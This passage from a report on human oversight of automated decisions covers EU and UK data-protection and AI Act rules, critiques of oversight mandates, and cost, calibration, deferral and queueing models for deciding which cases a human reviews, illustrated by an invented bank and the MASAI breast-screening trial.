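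The CJEU disagreed. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse consumers with low scores a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation because it would not have counted as the decision-maker, and the lender could not have given her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

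Article 22 therefore still covers a score when a loan officer signs whatever it indicates. A score that loan officers weighed against other evidence, and often departed from, would be a different case. The ruling applies less directly to a company that calculates its own scores, because no second organisation is involved and the gap does not arise. The dispute would then be about whether the company's employee had any real part in the decision.

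The EU may soon amend Article 22. In April 2026 the country chairing negotiations among member states circulated a draft that keeps the prohibition but clarifies that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks with the European Parliament cannot begin until the Parliament has agreed its own position. The existing article applies until the two agree on a text.

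### Involvement and intervention in British law

Britain has already replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new articles do not apply to decisions made before 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. For example, a lender can now rely on a legitimate business interest to automate refusals, without showing that automation is necessary for the contract. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health records, so a British health insurer has gained much less freedom than a lender.

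The safeguards apply to every significant decision that is solely automated. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them respond to it, provide human intervention if they ask, and let them contest the outcome. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement".

*What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator, distinguishes "human involvement" from "human intervention". Involvement happens while the decision is being made and determines whether the rules on automated decisions apply. Intervention happens afterwards, at the request of the person affected.

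Suppose a lender refuses a loan application on Tuesday. If a loan officer read the file beforehand and could have approved it, she was involved, and the decision was not solely automated. If she first reads it on Friday because the applicant has complained, her review is an intervention. The work may be the same, but by Friday the applicant has gone three days without the loan.

An organisation normally has a month to respond to such a request, so the British model does not require an approval step. In the ICO's view, an organisation's own spot checks do not count as human intervention, because the right belongs to the person affected, who does not initiate those checks.

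Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, notes that the old prohibition gave organisations a reason to include a person, because Article 22 did not apply when that person had real involvement. That reason is now weaker for most data. Some organisations will presumably drop reviewers who only ever clicked "approve", which would do little harm, but others may drop reviewers who were catching mistakes, leaving applicants to notice the mistakes and complain.

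### Being able to stop the system

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI used to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide who qualifies for public benefits, as well as AI that performs safety functions in products such as medical devices. The credit category excludes fraud detection, so a risk score like the invented bank's would probably fall outside it even if the bank operated in the EU.

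The company that develops a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must let those people understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Article 14 also requires the design to help them remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

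None of this generally requires approval before the system acts, so the overseer can be what Baum and Laux call a switch instead of a gate. Article 14 would let an employer use software to reject 400 applicants overnight, provided someone competent could overrule it. But those rejections could still be solely automated decisions under the GDPR, so the employer would need one of the three exceptions and would have to review a rejection if the applicant asked.

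Article 14 requires human approval for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, such as by comparing faces in a crowd with a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. That could exempt many of the organisations most likely to use the technology.

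Two checks help most when the reviewers make different mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both. But both reviewers look at the same two photographs, so their errors may overlap. If the second is fooled by half of the false matches that fool the first, 5% get through. Adding a second reviewer also means that more correct matches are rejected. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of them, the pair rejects 19%.

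These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In May 2026 the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them (Society for Computers & Law, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and the amendment came into force in July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Until then, Article 14 is useful as a design guide, but no regulator can enforce it against a high-risk system.

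### What makes involvement meaningful

Recording a reviewer's name in a log does not satisfy any of these laws. The EU's data-protection authorities say in their guidelines that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture" and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In practice, the reviewer also needs enough information and time.

Authority means being able to change the outcome without asking permission or being punished for it. If a manager questions a reviewer every time she disagrees with the software, but never when she agrees, she has less authority than her job description suggests.

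The competence a reviewer needs depends on the decision. California requires a clinician who can evaluate the specific issues in the case, so a dermatologist may not be qualified to refuse heart surgery. For automated decisions in general, the ICO expects reviewers to understand the system's outputs, limitations and risks. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the regulator does not regard designing or building a system as meaningful involvement, because that work happens before any real decision. The analyst who chose the invented bank's cut-off is therefore not meaningfully involved in the decisions based on it.

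A reviewer also needs more than the system's conclusion. When the person affected requests a review, the ICO expects the reviewer to see all the relevant data the system used and any new evidence that person provides. If the bank's reviewer saw only a score of 87 and two buttons, she would have no basis for judging the decision.

Time gets less attention in these texts, but the other conditions do little without it. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Every refusal had a doctor's name on it. Cigna faces a lawsuit over its methods and says that the process "is not powered by AI" (WUSF's *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* (2026)). Even if that is right, 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical record. The invented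 bank could create the same problem by cutting staff until one reviewer had to clear all 300 held transfers in an eight-hour day. She would have 96 seconds for each instead of six minutes, and would have to stop phoning customers.

An Austrian court looked at how an organisation worked in practice to decide whether its decisions were solely automated. According to Shoosmiths, the factors that counted against a finding that they were included training advisers to make independent assessments, routinely scrutinising the results, keeping records and discussing outcomes with the people concerned. Many organisations may do less than this. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

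### The cases that never reach a person

Careful review of the cases that a threshold rule sends to a person does nothing to change the legal position of the rest.

A lender that receives 1,000 applications a day might have software approve 600 with high scores, refuse 250 with low scores and send the 150 in between to loan officers. In that case 850 of the decisions are solely automated, even if the lender describes the process as having a human in the loop. In Britain the lender must provide the safeguards for all 850, including the approvals, because entering into a loan has legal effects. In the EU one of the three exceptions must also apply. If the loan officers nearly always follow the score, some of the other 150 decisions may count as solely automated too.

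The lender could also send the 250 refusals to its loan officers, much as California requires for medical refusals. If the officers had the authority, competence, information and time to reach their own conclusions, only the 600 approvals would remain solely automated. At six minutes each, the extra reviews would take 25 hours of staff time a day. If the lender reviewed refusals only on request, and one refused applicant in ten asked, the reviews would take two and a half hours. However, the lender would miss mistakes affecting people who didn't understand the refusal or had no energy left to argue. The ICO also recommends monitoring the results of these reviews, because the system may be at fault if reviewers regularly change decisions.

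Mistakes in the automated group can be expensive. In 2025 Hamburg's data-protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 after its software refused credit cards to applicants with good credit and the company failed to explain the refusals adequately. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection* (2025) explains that the company was fined for breaching its duties to give people information, not for automating the decisions.

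The invented bank is in an easier position. When it sends a transfer that a customer has requested, it is following her instructions, and few people would call that a significant decision about her. The hold is automated too. A 23-minute wait is unlikely to affect her significantly, but a hold of several days on a house deposit might. The bank would take on more duties if it added a second cut-off, above which the software refused transfers outright. Some of those refusals could be significant decisions with no person involved, even though reviewers still handled every transfer between the two cut-offs.

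### Green's case against oversight mandates

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that laws like these can do harm. Green surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some emphasised the discretion of the person in charge, and some required human input to be meaningful. Green concluded that all three approaches depend on people recognising when an algorithm is wrong, which they generally can't do. The evidence includes experiments in which people followed bad advice from software and overrode good advice.

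The second step of Green's argument is that the mandate legitimises systems that might not have been accepted without it. Officials who believe that a caseworker will catch the errors are more willing to buy a system that makes a lot of them. When the system harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker. Green would reverse the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

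One reply is that catching errors is only part of the purpose. A patient refused surgery may want to speak to someone who is responsible for the refusal and can change it, and California's telephone number rule at least gives her doctor such a person to call. This is a good reason to have a named decision-maker, but it doesn't answer the complaint about blame, because a reviewing doctor who has 1.2 seconds per case is formally responsible for decisions she had no real chance to judge.

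Johann Laux, Baum's co-author on the gate and the switch, accepts much of the evidence about human weakness. *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, so that others check them. Like Green, Laux wants evidence that oversight works, but he would improve the overseers' institutions, while Green would be readier to keep the algorithm out of use.

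Another reason to let only clinicians refuse care is that their review adds a cost to refusals but not to approvals, which discourages refusals even if the clinicians never disagree with the software. If a doctor's review costs an insurer $30, refusing a $20 blood test loses money, so the insurer will probably approve it. But the size of this effect depends on how long the review takes, since 1.2 seconds of a doctor's time at $150 an hour costs only five cents.

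Green wrote about governments, and the remedy is harder to apply to companies because banks buy software without a public vote. Regulators could still ask for the same evidence. The objection applies most strongly to laws that require only that a person be present, such as the Oklahoma bill, and less strongly to Utah's demand for independent judgement, provided that somebody enforces it. None of the replies shows that reviewers catch most errors. An insurer that obeys SB 1120 can identify the doctor who made each refusal but needs other evidence to show that the refusals were right.

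## Calculating the cut-off for review

For most transfers, the law lets the invented bank decide which ones a person should review. To decide, the bank needs to know how likely fraud must be before a review is worth its cost.

### Deriving the rule

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the transfer is fraudulent | Varies |
| L | Loss if a fraudulent transfer goes through | £2,000 |
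| d | Catch rate | 80% |
| c | Cost of one review | £5 |
| w | Cost of waiting to an honest customer | £3 |
| f | Share of honest held transfers that reviewers refuse | 2% |
| B | Cost of one wrongful refusal | £50 |

A held transfer is fraudulent with probability p, and the reviewer stops a fraudulent one with probability d. On average, then, holding it saves p × d × L. The bank pays c for the review whether or not the transfer is honest. Waiting and wrongful refusals only count as costs when it is honest, which has probability 1 − p, and together they come to w + fB. Review pays for itself when

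pdL ≥ c + (1 − p)(w + fB)

Moving every term that contains p to the left gives p(dL + w + fB) ≥ c + w + fB, and dividing gives the rule:

p ≥ (c + w + fB) / (dL + w + fB)

The right-hand side is the cut-off. At the bank, fB is £1, so the top of the fraction is £9, the average cost of a false hold. The bottom is £1,600 + £3 + £1, or £1,604. The cut-off is 9/1,604, about 0.56%, so the bank should review a transfer even if the odds are 177 to 1 that it is honest. An average transfer, at 0.2%, is well below the cut-off.

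The cut-off falls as the possible loss rises, because a false hold still costs about £9 while stopping a fraud saves more. The cut-off is 5.5% for a possible loss of £200, 0.8% for the customer's £1,400 payment to her builder, and 0.056% for £20,000. A bank that uses one cut-off for all amounts will therefore hold too many small transfers and too few large ones. If the possible loss is only £5, a review saves at most £4 on average but costs £5, so it isn't justified even when fraud is certain.

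The cost of waiting is the easiest input to get wrong, because customers bear it. A bank that ignored this cost would calculate a cut-off of 0.37%, but if the average wait cost an honest customer £30, the correct cut-off would be 2.2%.

### Why a worse reviewer should see fewer cases

At a catch rate of 80%, reviewing the 300 held transfers prevents £24,000 of fraud a day. The reviews, waits and refusals cost £2,640, so the net gain is £21,360. Research on why reviewers approve what they should stop gives a much lower catch rate, 13.6%. At that rate, reviewers would stop about two of the 15 frauds, saving £4,080. The cost would still be £2,640, so the net gain would be £1,440.

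The lower catch rate also raises the cut-off to 9/276, about 3.3%. A manager who learns that reviewers miss most frauds may want to send them more cases to be safe, but each extra review costs as much as before and now prevents much less. Suppose the 300 held transfers fall into three equal groups with different risks:

| Probability of fraud | Transfers | Net gain if d = 80% | Net gain if d = 13.6% |
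|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 100 | £16,744 | £2,136 |
| 3% | 100 | £3,912 | −£72 |
| 1% | 100 | £704 | −£624 |
| All | 300 | £21,360 | £1,440 |

Good reviewers are worth paying for in all three groups. With weak reviewers, the bank would gain £696 a day by releasing the 200 less risky transfers without review. About one more fraud would get through every two days, but 196 honest customers a day would no longer have to wait.

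That is still a poor outcome for the victims of the four frauds a day in those two groups, most of whom would have lost their money either way. The bank could do more for them by improving the review or adding an automated check. A lighter workload might improve the catch rate, as it did for Turan's simulated reviewer. If it does, the bank should recalculate the cut-off and hold somewhat more. If the bank lacks the staff to review everything above the cut-off, it has to start with the cases where it gains most from review.

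The formula treats the catch rate, d, as the same for every transfer, which is unlikely. A clumsy fraud is probably easier to score and easier for a person to recognise, so the catch rate just above the cut-off may be lower than the average. The bank can check this by measuring the catch rate separately for low-scoring held transfers.

### Calibration

The rule only works if the software's probabilities are roughly calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 2% of cases scored 2% turn out to be harmful. Scores can rank cases correctly without being calibrated. If the software doubled every probability, the riskiest 300 transfers would still be the same 300, but a cut-off of 0.56% would hold transfers with a true risk as low as 0.28%.

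Suppose the bank's scores are four times too low, so that transfers scored 0.5% are fraudulent 2% of the time. The software releases them, and the bank forgoes about £23 on each. If the scores are four times too high, the software holds transfers scored 0.6% whose true risk is 0.15%, and the bank loses about £6.60 on each. The bank loses more per transfer when scores are too low, but scores that are too high may affect many more transfers, because low-risk ones are so common.

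To check calibration, the bank can take 10,000 released transfers that scored about 0.5%, just below the cut-off, and count how many customers later report fraud. If the scores are well calibrated, the count should be about 50, though chance alone could easily produce anything from 36 to 64. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a system only needs to place each case on the correct side of the cut-off, which reduces the work. The bank can tolerate a score of 20% that should have been 40%, since it would hold the transfer in either case, so it should concentrate its checks around the cut-off of 0.56%.

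Held cases are harder to check. *PixSim* (2026), which describes a simulator of fraud in instant payments, notes that nobody observes whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. If a reviewer refuses a transfer and the customer doesn't object, the bank's records contain only the reviewer's opinion. Scores trained on those records may predict refusals instead of fraud. The simulator avoids this problem by recording whether each payment was fraudulent, which no real bank can do.

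Outcomes also arrive late, because a victim may take weeks to realise that a payment was a scam. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes automating decisions only in score ranges where random audits have had time to produce results that support automation. Analysts decide the remaining cases. This is cautious, but it stops a bank from assuming that the payments it released last week were safe because no one has complained yet.

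### The confidence that language models report

AI agents often have no fraud score built from years of outcomes, so designers ask a language model how confident it is and base the cut-off on its answer. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) measured how misleading such scores can be. One model answered questions about company financial reports, and a second, stronger model scored each answer from 0 to 1. If the score was too low, the first model could revise its answer, with up to ten attempts in total.

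On 1,476 hard questions, 12.2% of the first attempts that scored at least 0.95 were wrong. If the scores had been calibrated probabilities of being right, at most 5% would have been wrong. With a pass mark of 0.90, 13.5% of the answers that passed on the first attempt were wrong, compared with 24.7% of those that passed only after revision. The questions that needed several attempts were presumably harder, but the second model's score did not reflect this.

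The scores were still useful. When Cho and Sun required a perfect 1.00 and allowed all ten attempts, only 1.5% of the accepted answers were wrong. A designer can therefore use a model's confidence to sort answers, but has to measure how often answers at each level are wrong. A pass mark of 0.95 chosen without this measurement could let through more than twice as many errors as it appears to.

### From Chow's rule to learned deferral

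C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) deals with pattern-recognition machines, which assign each input to a class, such as a letter of the alphabet. Under Chow's rule, the machine rejects an input, leaving it unclassified, whenever the probability of its best guess is below a threshold. For a given share of rejected inputs, this rule leaves the fewest errors among the rest.

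With two classes, the rule has the machine decline to classify a band of uncertain cases. If declining is a fifth as bad as a mistake, the band covers cases where the probability of one class is between 20% and 80%. The bank's formula gives the lower edge of such a band. If the reviewer is perfect and waiting and wrongful refusals cost nothing, the formula reduces to c/L, or 0.25%.

At the upper edge, the software would refuse a transfer without human review. Refusing all 300 held transfers would prevent £30,000 of fraud and wrongly refuse 285 customers at a cost of £50 each, a net gain of £15,750. Good reviewers gain more than this, but weak ones gain less than a tenth of it. On these figures, a bank with weak reviewers would do better to refuse every held transfer automatically, but £50 probably understates the harm to a customer who cannot appeal to anyone, and automatic refusals can bring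 additional legal duties.

Chow's proof assumes that the probabilities are exact. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that the rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors. If a system is overconfident about one class and underconfident about another, no single threshold corrects both mistakes. They proposed a separate threshold for each class and tested it on identifying crops, such as carrots and potatoes, in optical and radar images of farmland. Their rule was more accurate than Chow's at the same rejection rates. However, the test overstates the advantage because they chose the thresholds on the same data they used to measure accuracy, and five adjustable thresholds can always fit a set of data at least as well as one. A bank could similarly use separate cut-offs for different types of account,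 such as business and personal, if the score is wrong in different ways for each.

Chow's rule also doesn't account for who handles the rejected cases. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) describes it as the special case in which the second decider is always right. Reviewers make mistakes, and more often on some kinds of cases than others. "Learning to defer" methods therefore train a system to compare its own chance of being right with the reviewer's.

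Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed such a framework in 2018. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag objected that it did not let the model adapt to the particular expert. A simpler approach is to train the model as usual, estimate how uncertain the model and the expert each are about a case, and give the case to whichever is less uncertain. Training the model and the deferral rule together can work better, because the model can then specialise in the cases it does not defer.

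In the bank's formula, learned deferral gives each case its own catch rate, d. Suppose two transfers each have a 2% chance of being fraudulent. In the first, a phone call would probably expose a fake invoice, so the catch rate might be 80% and the cut-off 0.56%. In the second, the fraudster has coached the victim to lie to the bank, so the catch rate might be only 13.6% and the cut-off 3.3%. The 2% risk is above the first cut-off but below the second, so the bank should hold the first transfer for review and find a different safeguard for the second. To learn the difference, the system needs many past cases that show both the reviewer's decision and whether the payment was fraudulent, and the bank often doesn't know whether the payments it refused were fraudulent.

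Most of these methods also assume that a reviewer is equally accurate all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead models accuracy as rising while the reviewer gets used to the task and then falling with fatigue. Because each referral leaves the reviewer a little more tired for the next one, the system has to plan a sequence of referrals instead of judging each case alone. It may decide a moderately difficult case itself to save the reviewer's attention for a harder one later.

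### Choosing a threshold from pilot data

An organisation that buys an AI system usually cannot retrain it to defer to a person. Cho and Sun's method, published in November 2026, needs only the system's outputs and experts who can judge them. It chooses the score an answer must reach to be released without review and the number of attempts the system gets before the question goes to a person. Their case study had 30 candidate rules, each combining one of three minimum scores with a limit of one to ten attempts.

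1. The organisation fixes the candidate rules, the highest error rate it will tolerate among released answers (5% in the study) and the risk it will accept of choosing a rule that exceeds this rate (10%).
2. It runs the system on pilot questions, giving each one a pass mark chosen at random. When an answer first passes, an expert judges whether it is right. The pilot continues until the experts have judged a set number of answers.
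3. For each rule, it counts the judged answers that the rule would have released and how many were wrong. It then calculates how likely so few errors would be if the rule's true error rate were 5%. After 45 answers without an error, for example, that probability is just under 10%.
4. It raises the standard of proof because it is testing 30 rules, and a bad one could pass by luck. The correction, a weighted version of the Holm procedure, limits the total chance of approving any bad rule to 10%. With this correction, 88 answers without an error are enough to approve a rule that allows all ten attempts.
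5. Among the approved rules, it picks the one that released the largest share of pilot questions. If it cannot approve any, every question goes to a person.

The pilot has at least a 90% chance of producing a rule whose true error rate is no more than 5%. This guarantee is called "finite-sample" because it holds for the number of answers the experts actually judged, without assuming that it is very large. It holds even if the scores aren't calibrated or don't rise with accuracy.

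The method needs the pilot questions to be independent and typical of the questions that come later. The models and their settings must stay the same, so the guarantee no longer holds after a supplier's update. The method treats the experts' judgements as correct, even when they are mistaken. The 5% limit applies to the average over all released answers, so a rule could meet it while making most of its errors on one group of customers, or on the questions where errors do the most harm.

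In the case study, Cho and Sun repeated the calibration 30 times for each number of judgements and tested the chosen rules on 1,000 other questions. With 1,000 judgements, the method sent every question to a person in 27 of the 30 runs. With 5,000, it released an average of 24% of the answers, and about 1.2% of those were wrong. A simpler rule, which released an answer after five consecutive scores of at least 0.95, automated 77% of the questions but had an error rate of 5.7%. The judgements came mostly from the benchmark's answer key and a corrected grading program, so the study did not test how consistent a team of experts would be.

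Collecting 5,000 judgements to automate a quarter of the work takes considerable time. If judging an answer takes as long as producing one, the organisation only recovers that time after another 20,000 questions. On the hard questions, 800 judgements were never enough to approve a rule at the 5% tolerance, although the best rule had an observed error rate of only 1.5%. The closer a rule's true error rate is to the tolerance, the more evidence it takes to tell them apart. In Cho and Sun's simulations, experts had to judge 600 answers when the gap was five percentage points and 16,300 when it was one. Cho and Sun also proved that no method can avoid this steep increase.

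The invented bank would find the method hard to use because fraud is so rare. About 0.05% of the transfers it releases are fraudulent. To show with 90% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need a random sample of at least 2,302 released transfers with no fraud. Even though the true rate is about half the limit, a sample of that size would contain no fraud only about three times in ten. The method is better suited to work like answering customers' questions, where mistakes are more common and an expert can recognise one straight away.

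### Threshold routing in breast screening

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial used a threshold to allocate radiologists' attention among real patients. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in south-west Sweden to either double reading or AI-supported screening.

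In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above the software also marked suspicious areas on the image. They were told to view these marks only after reading the image without them. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the threshold determined whether a second radiologist read it too.

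*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, breaks down by score the cancers found among the first 40,000 women in the AI group. Radiologists found six cancers in 30,464 examinations that scored 1 to 7, 30 in 6,351 that scored 8 or 9, and 208 in 2,875 that scored 10. The second reader saw only the examinations that scored 10, which were about 7% of the total and contained 85% of the cancers found. At 50 readings an hour, a rate Lång and colleagues use for their own estimates, examinations that scored 1 to 7 took about 100 hours of reading per cancer found. Those that scored 10 took about half an hour per cancer, counting both readers.

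*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) report the results for the whole trial. A false alarm here means doctors called a woman back for more tests and found no cancer.

| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
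|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers diagnosed later, before the next screening or within two years | 1.55 per 1,000 women | 1.76 per 1,000 women |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Counting the cancers diagnosed later is a stricter test than counting those found at screening, because some tumours found at screening would never have harmed the patient. Later diagnoses were 12% less common in the AI group, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial did not show a reduction. It did rule out an increase of more than 20%, as it was designed to do.

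The threshold accounts for most of the reduction in work, since about nine in ten women had one reader instead of two. The extra cancers found can't all be attributed to it, because the trial also gave radiologists the scores and the marked images. Lång and colleagues hoped that knowing the score would make readers more alert to cancer in high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms in low-risk ones. If it did, the score helped readers find cancers as well as determining which images got a second reader. The radiologists still used their own judgment. They were instructed to call back all women in the highest score category, which covered about 1% of examinations, except for obvious false alarms, but Hernström and colleagues report that only 39% were called back.

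The trial provides little information about leaving low-scoring mammograms unread. Doing so would have saved most of the remaining work, but screening would have missed the six cancers in the lowest-scoring group. The formula could show whether finding one of those cancers is worth 100 hours of a radiologist's time, but only after someone had put a value on finding it.

A threshold copied from the trial might not work the same way elsewhere. The supplier had set the software to give each score to about a tenth of examinations, but only 7.2% of those in the trial scored 10. A clinic that had hired second readers for the expected number would have hired too many. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a newer version of the software gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version in the trial.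 When Google tried its mammography system at 12 sites, the live cases differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold needed recalibrating, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. The invented bank should likewise check its cut-off against fresh outcomes whenever its supplier updates the risk score, even if the scores look the same to reviewers.

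## Staffing the queue, setting deadlines and escalating

Once the cut-off has set how many transfers are held, how long they wait depends on the number of reviewers. The invented bank holds 300 transfers in an eight-hour day, or 37.5 an hour. Four reviewers, each finishing ten an hour, can clear 40 an hour, but transfers still queue because suspicious-looking payments arrive unevenly. Sometimes eight arrive in five minutes and the reviewers fall behind. At other times a reviewer has nothing to do, and that idle time can't be saved for the next rush.

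### How long a held transfer waits

Call centres have long had the same problem, and many estimate waits with a formula called Erlang C, after the Danish engineer who studied telephone traffic in the early twentieth century. It assumes that cases arrive independently at an average rate of λ an hour, that each of c reviewers finishes μ an hour on average, and that a case waits only when every reviewer is busy. The ratio a = λ/μ is the work that arrives each hour, here 3.75 hours of reviewing. The probability that a new case has to wait is

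P = A / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c−1)! + A), where A = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

and the average wait in hours is

W = P / (cμ − λ)

The denominator of the second fraction is the team's spare capacity. With four reviewers, P is 86.5% and the spare capacity is 2.5 cases an hour, so the average wait is 0.865/2.5 hours, or about 21 minutes.

| Transfers held per day | Reviewers | Share of time each is busy | Average wait before review |
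|---|---|---|---|
| 285 | 4 | 89% | 11 minutes |
| 300 | 4 | 94% | 21 minutes |
| 315 | 4 | 98% | 93 minutes |
| 300 | 5 | 75% | 2 minutes |
| 315 | 5 | 79% | 3 minutes |

Adding a fifth reviewer cuts the wait by almost 90%, because spare capacity rises from 2.5 cases an hour to 12.5. If the bank keeps four reviewers and holds increase by 5%, spare capacity falls to 0.6 cases an hour and the wait more than quadruples.

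These are long-run averages, and a single shift may never reach them. Four reviewers who start each morning with an empty queue would probably keep the average wait below 20 minutes even with 315 holds, because the day ends long before the queue builds up. But if they leave unfinished cases for the next morning, the backlog can grow for weeks before anyone realises the team is too small.

Absences and bursts increase delays. If one of the four reviewers is ill, the other three can clear only 30 cases an hour, and about 60 remain at the end of the day. If 100 transfers arrive in the first hour after payday, all four reviewers clear 40 in that hour, and the last customer waits about an hour and a half.

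A few long reviews can also make the wait much longer. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula in which the wait is proportional to (1 + v)/2, where v is the variance of review times divided by the square of their average. Erlang C assumes that v is 1. If every review took exactly six minutes, v would be zero and the bank's wait would fall to about 10 minutes. If 19 reviews in 20 took three minutes and the other took 63, the average would still be six minutes, but the wait would be roughly an hour.

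Bartolucci and Vivo are mainly concerned with AI tools that speed up most tasks but occasionally make a mistake that takes hours to repair. In their example, a tool cuts the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51 but still lengthens the queue unless the team was already busy more than 76% of the time. A bank that gives its reviewers such a tool should therefore measure waiting time as well as average review time.

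A formula is enough to staff one team with one queue. Facebook built a simulator to forecast staffing for its content reviewers because its review queues differ from a call centre's in scale and in how cases move between queues, according to *QUEST* (2021).

### Hiring, holding less or changing the order

When the queue grows, the bank can add staff, raise the cut-off, or review the most costly cases first. To compare these options, it needs to put a price on waiting. Suppose the £3 cost to an honest customer covers the 27 minutes that an average case takes with four reviewers, including the review itself. Waiting then costs the customer about 11p a minute.

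A fifth reviewer costs £400 a day at the bank's current rate and saves 285 honest customers more than 18 minutes each. That time is worth about £590, so the reviewer is worth hiring. But if the actual wait with four reviewers is only 12 minutes, as it might be in single shifts, the time saved is worth about £310, which is less than the reviewer costs. Hiring also takes months, so it can't shorten this afternoon's queue.

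Raising the cut-off shortens the wait immediately, but the victims of the frauds it lets through lose money. Suppose the bank releases the 15 least risky transfers, each with a 1% chance of fraud. It gives up about £106 a day that reviewing them would have gained, but halves the wait for everyone else, which is worth about £300. Releasing all 100 transfers at that risk level would cut the wait to just over a minute, but the bank would give up £704 to save its other customers about £400.

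Britain has raised a cut-off of this kind. A bank that suspects a transaction involves criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency (NCA) for consent to proceed. Requests rose by 81% in one year, and many did not lead to any seizure of money. In January 2023 the threshold for transactions on an account rose from £250 to £1,000, according to the government's *Guidance on money laundering reporting obligations*.

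If reviewers start with the cases where delay does the most harm, more of the waiting falls on people whom it hurts less. This requires neither more staff nor fewer holds, though it doesn't shorten the average wait if all reviews take about the same time.

### A cut-off that moves with the queue

The 15 transfers above were worth reviewing when reviewers were free but not when the team was nearly at capacity, so the best cut-off depends on how many cases are already waiting. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, criticise social media platforms for using fixed thresholds even though the numbers of posts and reviewers fluctuate. Their method sends a post to a person only if the expected loss from relying on the software exceeds the loss from the extra delay, which it estimates from the number of similar posts waiting.

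*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the best rule for when a language model should pass a question to an expert. Its main experiments set a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert review and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. If experts answered instantly, the system should send them any question the model has less than a 75% chance of getting right. Because experts finish a question in only 35% of rounds, the paper's formula lowers that threshold to at most 69% even when the queue is empty, and further as the queue grows.

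The system must also learn how accurate the model is, but it sees the right answer only when it passes a question to an expert. If the model gets a few early answers right by luck, the system could overestimate its accuracy, stop passing on questions and never correct the error. Saketos and colleagues' method therefore assumes the lowest plausible accuracy until it has more evidence. In simulations with mathematical and medical questions, when review was slow, the method generally did much better than methods that ignored the queue, though ignoring the queue did little harm when the experts kept up. The simulated experts were always right, whereas a bank's reviewers can make mistakes.

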